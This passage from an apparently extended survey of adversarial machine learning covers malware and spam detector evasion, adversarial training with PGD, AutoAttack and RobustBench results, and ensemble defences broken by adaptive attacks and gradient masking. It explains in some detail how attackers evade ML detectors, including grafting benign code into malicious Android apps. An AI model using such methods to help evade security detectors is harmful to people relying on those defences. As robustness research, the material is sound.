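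Another simulated attacker changed malicious apps to resemble benign ones feature by feature. This took more changes, but the malicious apps eventually had almost the same feature values as the benign ones, and no choice of weights can separate apps with the same feature values. Demontis and colleagues attributed this weakness to the features rather than the learning method. They also tried a version of Sec-SVM that used only manifest features, which their attacker could not remove, but it caught considerably less malware even without an attack.

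### Predicting robustness from even explanations

Simulating an attack on a nonlinear detector can take thousands of steps per app. In *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020) looked for a check that needs less computation. Their explanations list how much each feature contributed to a decision. If a few features contributed most of the score, changing those few should be enough to reverse the decision.

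They measured the evenness of an explanation in two ways. Take a message to the toy spam filter in which "prize", "free" and "claim" contribute 4, 2 and 1 points. The largest contribution is 4/7 of the total, the largest two are 6/7, and all three are 1. The first measure, which comes from the early work on spam by Kołcz and Teo and by Biggio and colleagues, adds these shares and rescales the result:

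E₁ = 2/(m − 1) × (m − sum of the shares) = 2/2 × (3 − 17/7) ≈ 0.57,

where m is the number of contributions. E₁ is 0 if one feature contributes everything and 1 if all contribute equally. The second measure divides the total by m times the largest contribution, which gives E₂ = 7/(3 × 4) ≈ 0.58. It is also 1 when all the contributions are equal.

Melis and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on Drebin's features and attacked each by adding features to malicious apps. For each app, they compared the evenness of the explanation with how well the classifier withstood the attack. The table gives the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if they put the apps in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Here E₁ measures evenness, and the explanations come from Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradient along a path from an empty app to the real one. For a linear classifier,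 this gives the weight of each feature that is present.

| Classifier | Apps from 2010–2012 | Apps from 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Ordinary linear SVM | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Nonlinear SVM | 0.94 | 0.79 |

Every correlation is weaker on the newer apps, and with E₂ the one for ridge regression is only 0.08. The results also depend on the explanation method. The plain gradient of a linear classifier is the same for every app, so it can't show which decisions are fragile. For the nonlinear SVM on newer apps, more even gradients went with lower robustness.

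These correlations compare apps under a single classifier. Melis and colleagues also compared the classifiers' average evenness with their detection rates under attack and again found a clear relationship, but five kinds of classifier is a small sample to generalise from. Evenness therefore looks useful for a first screening of linear detectors, but not as a replacement for testing them with an attack.

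The simulated attacker switched on entries in a list of features, and nobody built the corresponding apps. Evenness predicted how many entries the attacker had to switch on, which is a good measure of robustness only if each entry takes the attacker some separate effort.

### Swapping one feature for another

One reason to doubt this is that attackers can often replace a feature with another that does the same job. The usual model of a spammer's costs, due to Lowd and Meek, is

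c(x′, x) = Σ aᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|,

where x is the message the spammer would ideally send, x′ is the one actually sent, and aᵢ is how much feature i matters to the spammer. Replacing "money" with "cash" changes two features under this formula, and the spammer pays for both. In practice the message says the same thing as before. In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), Li and Vorobeychik put interchangeable features into groups and changed the formula so that a swap within a group costs nothing. Their groups can include synonyms, misspellings, and words with a letter replaced by a similar-looking digit.

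They then tested four kinds of spam filter on emails from the energy company Enron, using 5 to 1,000 features. Without an attacker, adding features stopped reducing the error beyond a certain point. The best number of features was generally higher when there was an attacker, and evasion could account for most of the remaining errors. Allowing substitutions could raise the error further, especially when the groups were large.

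Swapping one word for another changes a linear filter's score by the difference between their weights. If "money" and "cash" have equal weights, swapping them leaves the score unchanged. If the designer dropped "cash" from the vocabulary to save space, the swap removes the whole weight of "money". Even weights therefore help against swaps between words in the filter's vocabulary, but not against misspellings outside it, which have no weight.

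Li and Vorobeychik's simplest defence replaces each group of interchangeable features with one feature that records whether any member of the group is present. They report that this makes filters considerably harder to evade, even though it reduces the number of features. The defence protects only against substitutions the designer thought of.

The difficulty of the attacker's search doesn't offer much protection either. Li and Vorobeychik (2018) explain in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* that finding the evasive message with the fewest changes is NP-hard for an attacker who can only query a linear filter with present-or-absent features. But some algorithms are guaranteed to find a message with close to the fewest changes, which is good enough for a spammer.

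### Attacks on working apps

The Sec-SVM test treated each feature as something that could be changed independently. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) altered working apps instead. An attack on a real app can use only changes the attacker is able to make, and the malicious part still has to work. The altered app should also look normal and survive routine processing, such as the removal of unused code.

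These conditions tie features together. Code that calls a system function needs suitable inputs and may depend on other parts of the app it came from. Some of those parts are also features, so adding the code can change other features too. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features. If x is the original list of features and δ is the change the attacker wants, the finished app has the features x + δ + η, where η is the side effects. The attacker doesn't choose η directly, and η can move the score in either direction.

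Suppose a malicious app has a score of 3 and no feature has an absolute weight above 0.5. The attacker must change at least six features to bring the score down to zero. But if one component borrowed from a harmless app adds 40 new features with an average weight of −0.1, it lowers the score by 4. The six-feature minimum still holds, but the attacker has taken only one action. Evenly distributed weights may make such a component more effective, because they give some influence to many harmless-looking features that ordinary training would almost ignore.

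Pierazzi and colleagues tested this with about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. They automatically added code from harmless apps to malicious ones without changing the malicious behaviour, and checked that the altered apps would install and start on a simulated phone. The attacker knew everything about the detector. They attacked only malicious apps that the detector had caught, and left out the runs in which their software failed while modifying the app.

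| | Ordinary detector | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Detected without an attack, out of 5,952 malicious apps | 5,330 (90%) | 4,108 (69%) |
| Attack runs in which the software did not fail | 89.5% | 80.4% |
| Evasive apps among those runs | 100% | 100% |
| Detected after the attack, if every software failure counts as a detection | about 9% | about 14% |

The last row is calculated from the rows above it, using assumptions that favor both detectors. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the failures to bugs in a research tool rather than to any limit to the attack. If so, better software would push both figures towards zero. Modifying an app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes.

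Sec-SVM forced the attack to change more features, over 50 on average, but the apps that evaded it looked much like those that evaded the ordinary detector. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features, as the original test of Sec-SVM did, overestimates its robustness. They tested two linear detectors on apps that are now many years old, so their result cannot show how well newer hardened detectors would do.

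The experiment by Pierazzi and colleagues also suggests that even weights reduce detection much more than the original test did. Before any attack, Sec-SVM missed 1,222 more malicious apps than the ordinary detector. Part of this loss came from the defence and part from the training method, which they say did not converge as well as the one they used for the ordinary detector. They had also chosen the weight limit to reduce AUROC, a measure of performance across all thresholds, by no more than 2%, but a small loss in AUROC can accompany a large loss in detection at the threshold in use. So neither the 21-point gap nor the slight loss that Demontis and colleagues measured on older apps, at a fixed 1% false-positive rate, is a clean estimate of how much even weights reduce detection.

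Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that an evasive version of a real app can exist only if an evasive feature list exists within the limits of what real edits can do. A certificate for feature lists therefore carries over to real apps, provided that its perturbation set includes every list a real edit could produce. A certificate for changes to at most 15 features is valid for those changes, but it does not cover an app in which one added component changes 50.

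### Do more changes leave more traces?

Defenders can reply that the more an attacker has to change an app, the more likely they are to break it or leave signs of tampering, even if each action changes many features. Demontis and colleagues make this argument for Sec-SVM. They set aside attacks that encrypt or thoroughly disguise an app's code, partly because the disguise can be detectable and can prompt closer inspection, such as running the app and watching what it does.

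According to Pierazzi and colleagues, an earlier attack by Yang and colleagues would probably have failed against Sec-SVM because it broke most of the apps it altered, typically after about ten modifications. An attack by Grosse and colleagues added unused permissions, which a simple check could find and remove. Another, by Rosenberg and colleagues, was designed for Windows programs and left signs that a defender could spot without machine learning.

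The software failures in the 2019 experiment may also be evidence of this. They affected 10.5% of the runs against the ordinary detector and 19.6% of those against Sec-SVM. When the attack had to make each app look harmless by a wide margin, rather than just get past the detector, the figures rose to 15% and 26.7%. Larger modifications evidently gave the software more chances to fail. But an attacker with thousands of malicious apps may not mind losing a quarter of them, and one with better tools might lose fewer.

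The altered apps are evidence against the defenders' reply. Pierazzi and colleagues compared general statistics of these apps with those of harmless ones. Apps that evaded Sec-SVM tended to have higher values, but the vast majority stayed within the range that covers 99.7% of harmless apps, and they differed little from the apps that evaded the ordinary detector. Pierazzi and colleagues compared one statistic at a time, so their results don't rule out unusual combinations that a trained detector could pick up. They call the comparison only a qualitative check.

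An attacker can also adapt to a known trace. In early trials, Pierazzi and colleagues' attack tended to add too many permissions, so they restricted what it could add. A defender who relies on traces therefore has to test the detector and the check for tampering together, against an attacker who knows about both.

A different defence is a monotonic classifier, in which adding features can never lower the malware score, however many the attacker adds. Incer and colleagues tried this on Windows malware in 2018. Pierazzi and colleagues report that such classifiers require considerable manual work to select features, and that on Windows malware they raised many false alarms and lowered the detection rate by 13% on average. They also suggest a reverse attack, which would start from a harmless app and add as little malicious code as possible, but they left testing it to future work.

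## Adversarial training and the features it leaves in use

A designer can limit every feature weight in a linear malware detector, but a deep network has no single list of such weights. The standard defence for image networks is adversarial training, which attacks the network throughout training and teaches it to classify the altered images correctly. The designer doesn't need to know in advance which features are safe. The network learns to rely less on features that the training attack can reverse, but it may still rely on features that only a different attack can reverse.

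### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ].

Here θ is the network's weights, and the loss L grows as the network gives less probability to the right answer y. The inner maximum is an attack, which looks for the member of S(x) on which the network does worst. The outer minimum is the defence, which adjusts the weights to make these worst losses small on average. If S(x) contains only x, the formula describes ordinary training.

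If the true inner maximum were low enough, no allowed change could fool the network on the training images. But nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network. Instead, PGD searches for an x′ with high loss, and training lowers the loss at the point it finds, so adversarial training doesn't produce a certificate.

For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem justifies treating x′ as an ordinary training example, because the gradient of the loss at the worst x′ shows how to change θ to reduce the maximum loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real networks, since they aren't smooth everywhere and PGD finds the worst point only approximately. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless found that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

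### Projected gradient descent, step by step

Suppose an image has two pixels with brightness x₁ = x₂ = 0.50, and the attacker may shift each by up to 0.10. The classifier computes a score f(x) = 0.6 − 2x₁ + x₂ and is right when the score is positive. The original score is 0.1, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−f)).

1. Pick a random starting point in the perturbation set, say (0.55, 0.56). The score there is 0.06, so the classifier is still right.
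2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which is about (0.97, −0.49). Brightening pixel 1 or darkening pixel 2 raises the loss.
3. Keep only the signs of the gradient and move each pixel by a fixed step, here 0.08. The new point is (0.63, 0.48).
4. Project this point back into the perturbation set. Both pixels must stay between 0.40 and 0.60, so 0.63 becomes 0.60 and 0.48 stays as it is.

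The score at (0.60, 0.48) is −0.12, so the attack has succeeded. Another step leads to (0.60, 0.40), where the score is −0.20. No allowed change can lower the score further, because the dual-norm formula limits the total drop to 0.10 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. Under an L2 limit, projection instead shrinks the whole change until its length is at most ε.

On a linear classifier, PGD always moves toward the worst corner, but a network's gradient changes from point to point, so the search can end at a local maximum. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different points, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

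The training attack has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained with a single large gradient step instead of PGD, the networks learned to classify the narrow range of images this produced but had no robustness to PGD. The network also has to be large enough. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class, even though they could learn the task when trained without an attack.

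They trained their main CIFAR-10 network on images altered by seven-step PGD, which could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same kind of network with ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the single-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

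### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is, so scores from different papers were hard to compare. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each defence. It counts the network as fooled on an image if any of the four succeeds.

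Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. They start with steps of 2ε and check their progress at set iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, they halve the step size and return to the best point found so far. This also helps them escape the endless loops that Doldo and colleagues found in ordinary PGD.

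These two attacks differ in the loss they try to raise. One uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, whose gradient can round to zero when a network is extremely confident. The other uses a ratio of the network's class scores:

−(score of the right class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the right class has the 5, the ratio is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 changes neither the decision nor the ratio, but it could reduce the cross-entropy gradient to zero. AutoAttack uses a variant of the ratio that targets particular wrong classes. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 79.67% under the cross-entropy attack, a high figure caused by gradient masking, and 41.16% under the ratio attack.

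The remaining two attacks are FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the decision, and Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses only the network's outputs. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For all but one, it found a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. Adversarially trained networks lost comparatively little accuracy. The accuracy of the network released by Mądry and colleagues fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

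RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. It excludes models with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop inside the classifier, because its maintainers say such designs often hinder gradient-based attacks without making the model much more robust. It also records the lowest accuracy found by any other attack, since AutoAttack still overestimates the robustness of some defences.

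The table compares the best scores listed in 2026 with early ones. The early ImageNet model is by Engstrom and colleagues, and Croce and Hein tested it on 1,000 images. The 2026 ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares RobustBench models with ordinary ones.

| Test and L∞ limit | Model | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
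| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best listed in April 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Engstrom and colleagues, 2019 | 63.4% | 27.6% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best listed in July 2026 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network on the same leaderboard scores 94.78% without an attack and 0% under one, so adversarial training makes a very large difference. But the best model still fails on more than a quarter of the images when an attacker can shift each pixel value by about 3%.

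The ImageNet score of 62.12% may be too high. The network that achieved it uses a component from *MeanSparse* (2024), which replaces feature values close to their average with that average. This removes small variations that an attacker might exploit, but it also disrupts the gradients that attacks use. On CIFAR-10, a similar model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but only 73.10% under an attack that worked around the component. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, RobustBench lists a drop from 44.78% to 42.25%. Bunzel gives only the AutoAttack score for ImageNet. The best ImageNet score before *MeanSparse* was 59.56%, so about 60% seems a safer estimate.

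Bunzel also compared the robust models' accuracy on unaltered images with that of ordinary networks of the same architecture. The 30 ImageNet models averaged 8.5 points lower, and the 41 CIFAR-10 models with an exact architectural match averaged 7.9 points lower. These gaps are approximate because the ordinary networks' accuracies come from published papers and model collections with different training methods.

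### The limits of more data and compute

Progress on CIFAR-10 has slowed. An early version of RobustBench already listed a model from October 2020 with 65.87% robust accuracy, and the 73.71% model dates from 2024. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) introduced the later model and examined whether larger networks and more training data could solve the problem.

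They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million artificial images of varying quality. They then fitted the loss on test images, which mixes performance with and without an attack, to

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. B and E depend on how closely the artificial images resemble real ones. The fitted formula also predicted results for image generators that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit.

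The fit showed that earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too few images. With the same compute as the previous record holder, a network less than a third its size reached 71.59% accuracy under attack, compared with the record holder's 70.69%. But in the fit, accuracy under attack levelled off near 90% even with unlimited perfect data. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that approaching this level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors, whereas their best model had taken a little over 10²¹ operations. The exact figure is uncertain because it extrapolates across about nine orders of magnitude, but scaling alone still looks impractical.

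To investigate the ceiling on accuracy, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best network. On average, they got about 64% right. If they had also classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%. They did much better on the unaltered versions of the 2,629 images, so the attack had made many of the pictures harder for people too.

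Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. This suggests that for about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images, the right answer doesn't stay the same throughout the 8/255 perturbation set. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the human raters and the network chose the same wrong class. For example, the attack had made a horse look like another animal. Without the invalid images, the best network scored 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy rose to 96.46%.

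The close match between the predicted ceiling and the human estimate may be partly a coincidence. The raters were three people from the research team, a small and unrepresentative sample, and the attack was designed to fool the network. An attack designed to fool people might have lowered the raters' score further. The 17-point gap between the network and the raters on valid images is better evidence that the network can still improve.

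Newer work hasn't removed the limit. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites evidence that better artificial images make adversarial training more efficient, but also that larger language models are not consistently more robust. According to Bunzel, the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. This could mean that progress has stalled or that researchers have moved on to other problems.

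### Attacks outside the training set-up

All the scores above are for attacks of the kind and size used in training. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply once the L∞ changes were slightly larger than those used in training. The network appeared to withstand fairly large L2 changes, but they tested this only with PGD, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on its true accuracy against L2 changes of that size.

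An L∞ limit and an L2 limit allow different changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 brightness values, three for each of its 1,024 pixels. An L∞ limit of 8/255 lets an attacker shift every value by that amount, which is a change with an L2 length of about 1.74, well over the usual L2 limit of 0.5. But an attacker with that L2 limit can shift a single value by 0.5, about 16 times as far as the L∞ limit allows. L∞ training never includes such a large change to one value, so the network may still depend on patterns that such a change can reverse.

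Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) measured the effect on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. A network trained against L∞ changes of up to 0.03 was about 51% accurate under that attack, but only about 16% accurate under L1 changes totaling up to 12.

Many changes that people barely notice are large by all of these measures. Moving a picture sideways by two pixels can turn a bright pixel at an edge dark, a change far larger than 8/255. Small rotations and colour shifts can also change pixel values this much. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* cites an attack that changes hue and saturation but not brightness, which lowered the accuracy of convolutional networks, a common kind of image network, to below 10% on CIFAR-10.

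In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi tested an adversarially trained network on attacks it had not been trained against. Its accuracy was about 49% under L∞ changes but about 5% under an attack that slightly warps the image. They then trained networks against a wider set of changes, defined by another neural network's measure of how different two images are. This protected them much better against warping and some other unfamiliar attacks, but lowered their accuracy on unaltered images and under the L∞ attack.

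Dai and colleagues' MultiRobustBench tests 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that worst-case accuracy across the attacks was worse than random guessing.

Some changes to training and architecture can also improve robustness to attacks that weren't used in training. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) modified the training method and the first layers of several ImageNet networks. Robustness to L∞ attacks improved, and robustness to L1 and L2 attacks, which weren't part of the training, improved even more.

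### Training against several norms

A designer who expects several kinds of attack can include them all in training. Tramèr and Boneh ran every kind of attack on each image and trained only on the most damaging result. An alternative is to train on all the results and average their losses. Both methods need a separate search for each kind of attack, so training against three norms takes about three times as many attack steps as training against one.

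Maini and colleagues combined the attacks in one search. At each step of PGD, their method tries an L∞, an L2 and an L1 step and keeps the one that raises the loss most. The search can find changes that a separate search in each norm would miss. On CIFAR-10, their network kept 47.0% accuracy when the attacker could choose the worst of the three norms for each image, compared with 40.6% for the best earlier method. Compared with a network trained only on L∞ attacks, it was about three points less accurate under those attacks and about two points less accurate on unaltered images.

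In this case, the network became slightly less robust to the original attack but much more robust to an attacker who can choose which attack to use. However, it trained against only three kinds of change, each with a fixed limit. These did not include warping or colour shifts, so the result doesn't show whether the network is robust to them.

### Whole shapes and separate parts

People usually recognise an animal by its shape, or by parts such as its head and legs, and small changes to pixels rarely hide these. Some researchers have therefore tried to make networks use the same evidence.

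In *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture*, Geirhos and colleagues (2018) showed people and networks pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People chose the shape about 96% of the time, compared with 22% for an ordinary ImageNet network. The researchers then repainted the training images in the styles of many different paintings, which made texture a poor guide to the right answer. A network trained on the repainted images chose the shape 81% of the time and coped better with many kinds of noise and distortion.

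These distortions didn't depend on the network under test, so they were fixed tests rather than adaptive attacks. The training method also gives little reason to expect robustness against a targeted search. The repainted images discourage the network from using texture, but they don't include the small changes that PGD would find. A network that recognises shape through lines and edges can still give the wrong answer when an attacker alters them slightly.

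Even the gain on ordinary distortions may not come from shape. In *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?* (2021), Mummadi and colleagues trained networks that relied more on shape but weren't correspondingly better at handling distorted images. They concluded that the variety of styles in the training images explained the improvement better than shape preference did.

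Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022) used parts more directly in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*. Their model first labels each region of an image as a part, such as a head or leg, or as background. A small classifier then names the object from this map of parts. Both stages train together on images in which people have marked the parts. If an attacker could change only one part, the classifier might still identify the object from the others.

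On three datasets, the part-based models were more accurate than a standard network, with and without an attack. At the same level of robustness, their accuracy on unaltered images was up to 15 points higher. Sitawarin and colleagues used adversarial training for both kinds of model, so the part-based design added to the benefit of that training. The part-based models also need part labels, which take people much longer to produce than one label per image.

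The parts may also fail together, because one network produces the whole map of parts from the same pixels. A single faint pattern across the image could make it mislabel the head, legs and body at once.

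## Combining many views of one image

One network can be wrong about every part of an image at once, so a designer might run several networks, or give one network several versions of the image, and combine the answers. Researchers call this an ensemble and its components members. If the members use different features, the combined decision depends on more features than any one member does, so an attacker should have to fool many members at once.

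### Why an ensemble seems safe

Suppose five classifiers each get 10% of images wrong and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote then fails only if at least three of them err on the same image, which happens about 0.9% of the time. *ATHENA* (2020) aims for a similar gain against attacks. Each member of its ensemble applies a different transformation to the image before classifying it, and the members can then vote. The paper reports that it was difficult to pick two or three transformations that worked against every attack, but that different transformations worked against different attacks. It therefore combines many weak defences, since some might work where others fail.

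The 0.9% figure holds only if the networks make mistakes independently, but networks trained on the same photographs tend to learn many of the same fragile patterns. An attack built for one member of an ensemble therefore often fools others too, which researchers call transfer. *To Tackle Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that transfer can seriously weaken an ensemble even if its members were trained independently, and proposes a training method meant to give them different weaknesses.

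But an ensemble can fail even if attacks never transfer between its members. Suppose two members use different pixels. Each has a score of 0.3, is right while its score is positive, and loses one point for each point of change to its own pixel. Changing the first pixel by 0.3 brings only the first member to its decision boundary, but an attacker can make both changes in the same image. The combined attack still has an L∞ size of 0.3, while its L2 size rises to 0.42 and its L1 size to 0.6. With k such members, the combined attack is k times as large in L1, √k times as large in L2, and no larger in L∞. Like even weights in a linear filter, the extra members mainly hinder an attacker with a limit on total change.

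The protection is stronger if a change that fools one member makes another more confident in the right answer. This requires the members' weaknesses to conflict, not just differ.

### Weak defences added together

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. Their attacker knew each defence in full and searched for the smallest L2 change that would defeat it. For each test they drew 100 images at random and attacked those the model classified correctly.

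They started with feature squeezing, a defence by Xu and colleagues. It classifies the original image, a copy with fewer colour levels, and a copy smoothed by giving each pixel the median value of its neighbourhood. If the three predictions differ too much, it flags the image as an attack. The two copies should complement each other, because reducing the colour levels erases small changes to many pixels and smoothing erases large changes to a few. Xu and colleagues had measured a detection accuracy of 99.74% on MNIST against attackers who ignored the defence.

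He and colleagues beat both components and the combination on every image they attacked. The table gives the average L2 size of the changes.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Fewer colour levels | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Smoothing | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On CIFAR-10, the search against colour reduction alone probably missed some smaller changes, which would make its figure of 0.945 too high. That figure is higher than the one for the combination, yet an adversarial image that passes the combined check must get nearly the same prediction with and without colour reduction, so it almost always fools colour reduction alone as well. The smallest change that fools colour reduction can therefore hardly be larger than the smallest that fools the combination. All the figures in the table are upper bounds on the smallest change that works.

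The combination forced the attacker to make larger changes to the image, by a factor of about 3.4 on MNIST and 2.8 on CIFAR-10. He et al. call these changes very small, although a change of 4.76 on MNIST is as large as fully reversing about 23 of the 784 pixels.

The next defence, by Abbasi and Gagné, used 21 networks to classify the ten digits. One network handled all ten, and each of the others specialised either in a subset of digits that attacks tend to confuse or in the digits outside such a subset. If the networks disagreed, the system treated the image as suspicious. He et al. attacked this defence by choosing a wrong digit and reducing the total loss of all the networks that could recognise it. For every image, they found a change that made all of those networks agree on the wrong digit, though the changes were 81% larger than those needed to fool a single network.

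The last target of He and colleagues combined three attack detectors from different research teams, not designed to work together. The system rejected an image if any detector flagged it. The attack treated "rejected" as an extra class and based its score on whichever detector gave the strongest sign of an attack at that moment, so one search could fool the classifier and all three detectors. The average change to the image rose only from 0.11 without detectors to 0.18 with all three.

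They suspected that transfer had made this easy, so they measured how often an attack on one detector also fooled the others. Attacks on the detector by Metzen and colleagues fooled the one by Feinman and colleagues 92% of the time. The rate was only 18% in the other direction, and about half or less in four of the six pairings. Transfer therefore explains only part of the result. The joint search succeeded even though many attacks on one detector failed against another, as in the two-pixel example.

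### Training the members to disagree

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang et al., 2019) introduced adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which, unlike the defences above, trains several networks to fail in different ways. It trains them together and adds a reward for diversity to their usual training loss.

ADP computes the reward by scaling each member's probabilities for the wrong classes into a vector of length 1 and measuring the volume that the members' vectors span. Suppose two members both recognise a dog. If both assign all their remaining probability to "cat", the vectors coincide and the area between them is 0. If one assigns it to "cat" and the other to "horse", the vectors are at right angles and the area is 1. The members can therefore agree on the right answer but differ on the most likely mistake, which should make it harder to push them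 all towards the same wrong class.

Pang and colleagues reported that an ADP ensemble of five networks was 44.2% accurate on CIFAR-10 under projected gradient descent (PGD) with L∞ changes of up to 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255. An ordinary ensemble was 37.4% accurate under the same attack. They acknowledged that larger changes still defeated their ensemble and suggested using disagreement among the members to detect such attacks.

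In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked the strongest released version, whose reported accuracy was 48.4% at the same limit. They noticed that the original attacks took only ten steps, each one tenth of the limit, and that PGD had been less effective than a nearly identical attack that starts from the unaltered image instead of a random point.

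The short steps probably explain both. In ten steps of 0.001, a pixel can move by at most 0.01, which is just enough to reach the limit from its original value. If PGD starts the pixel 0.005 below that value, it can get no further than 0.005 above it, so the attack could not reach many of the allowed images.

| Attack on the ADP ensemble | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
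| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| That attack, repeated | 0% |

Tramèr and colleagues used a different attack, by Brendel and colleagues, which starts from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original image. They attacked the ensemble's combined output, as the original evaluation had, and let the search run long enough. They didn't need to separate the ensemble's members or find out where they agreed.

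Tramèr and colleagues also broke EMPIR, in which three networks with different numerical precision take a majority vote. The vote changes only when a network changes its prediction, so it gives an attacker little guidance on how to alter the image. They attacked the average of the three networks' probabilities instead. This reduced EMPIR's accuracy to 1.5% at an L∞ limit of 0.031, so an attacker may not need to target the exact rule that combines the networks.

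Tramèr and colleagues claim only that earlier evaluations failed to show that these ensembles helped, not that ensembles can never help. Whether an ensemble helps depends a lot on how robust its members already are. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) covers systems that pass images through several vision networks before a language model answers questions about them, and reports that the least robust vision network limited the robustness of the whole system. That need not hold for every ensemble, since two strong members can outvote a weak one, but it gives designers a reason to strengthen each member first.

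### Gradient masking and randomness

A third ensemble in the study by Tramèr and colleagues looked robust for a different reason. Verma and Swami gave each class a codeword of zeros and ones and trained a separate network to predict each digit. The system picked the class with the closest codeword, so it should still be right when a few digits were wrong. They reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.031, and nearly 40% at a limit of 0.5.

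The second figure should have raised suspicion, because at that limit an attacker can turn every image grey, so no classifier should score above about 10% on ten classes. The attack must have missed images that would fool the classifier. Tramèr and colleagues traced the failure to a chain of functions applied after each network, which made the gradients numerically unstable. They removed those functions, changed the loss, targeted each wrong class in turn and restarted the search several times. These changes reduced accuracy at 0.031 to below 5%.

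This is gradient masking, a property of a defence that misleads gradient-based attacks without removing the inputs that fool it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied it in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). If part of a defence has no useful gradient, they run the full defence forwards but replace that part with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. If that part only cleans up the image, the replacement can often be a function that leaves the image unchanged.

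Random changes to the input can mask gradients too. If a defence adds fresh noise each time it classifies an image, the gradient also changes each time, and a single one may point the wrong way. In another paper from 2018, Athalye and colleagues introduced expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws:

∇ E[f_r(x)] = E[∇ f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) × (∇f_r₁(x) + … + ∇f_rₙ(x)).

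Here r stands for the defence's random choices, E is the average over them, and r₁ to rₙ are n independent draws. Suppose the gradient for one pixel is normally distributed with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. A single draw has the right sign only 54% of the time. The average of 100 draws has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its sign is right 84% of the time, and with 400 draws this rises to about 98%. Under an L∞ limit, PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so without averaging it would move this pixel almost at random.

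### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

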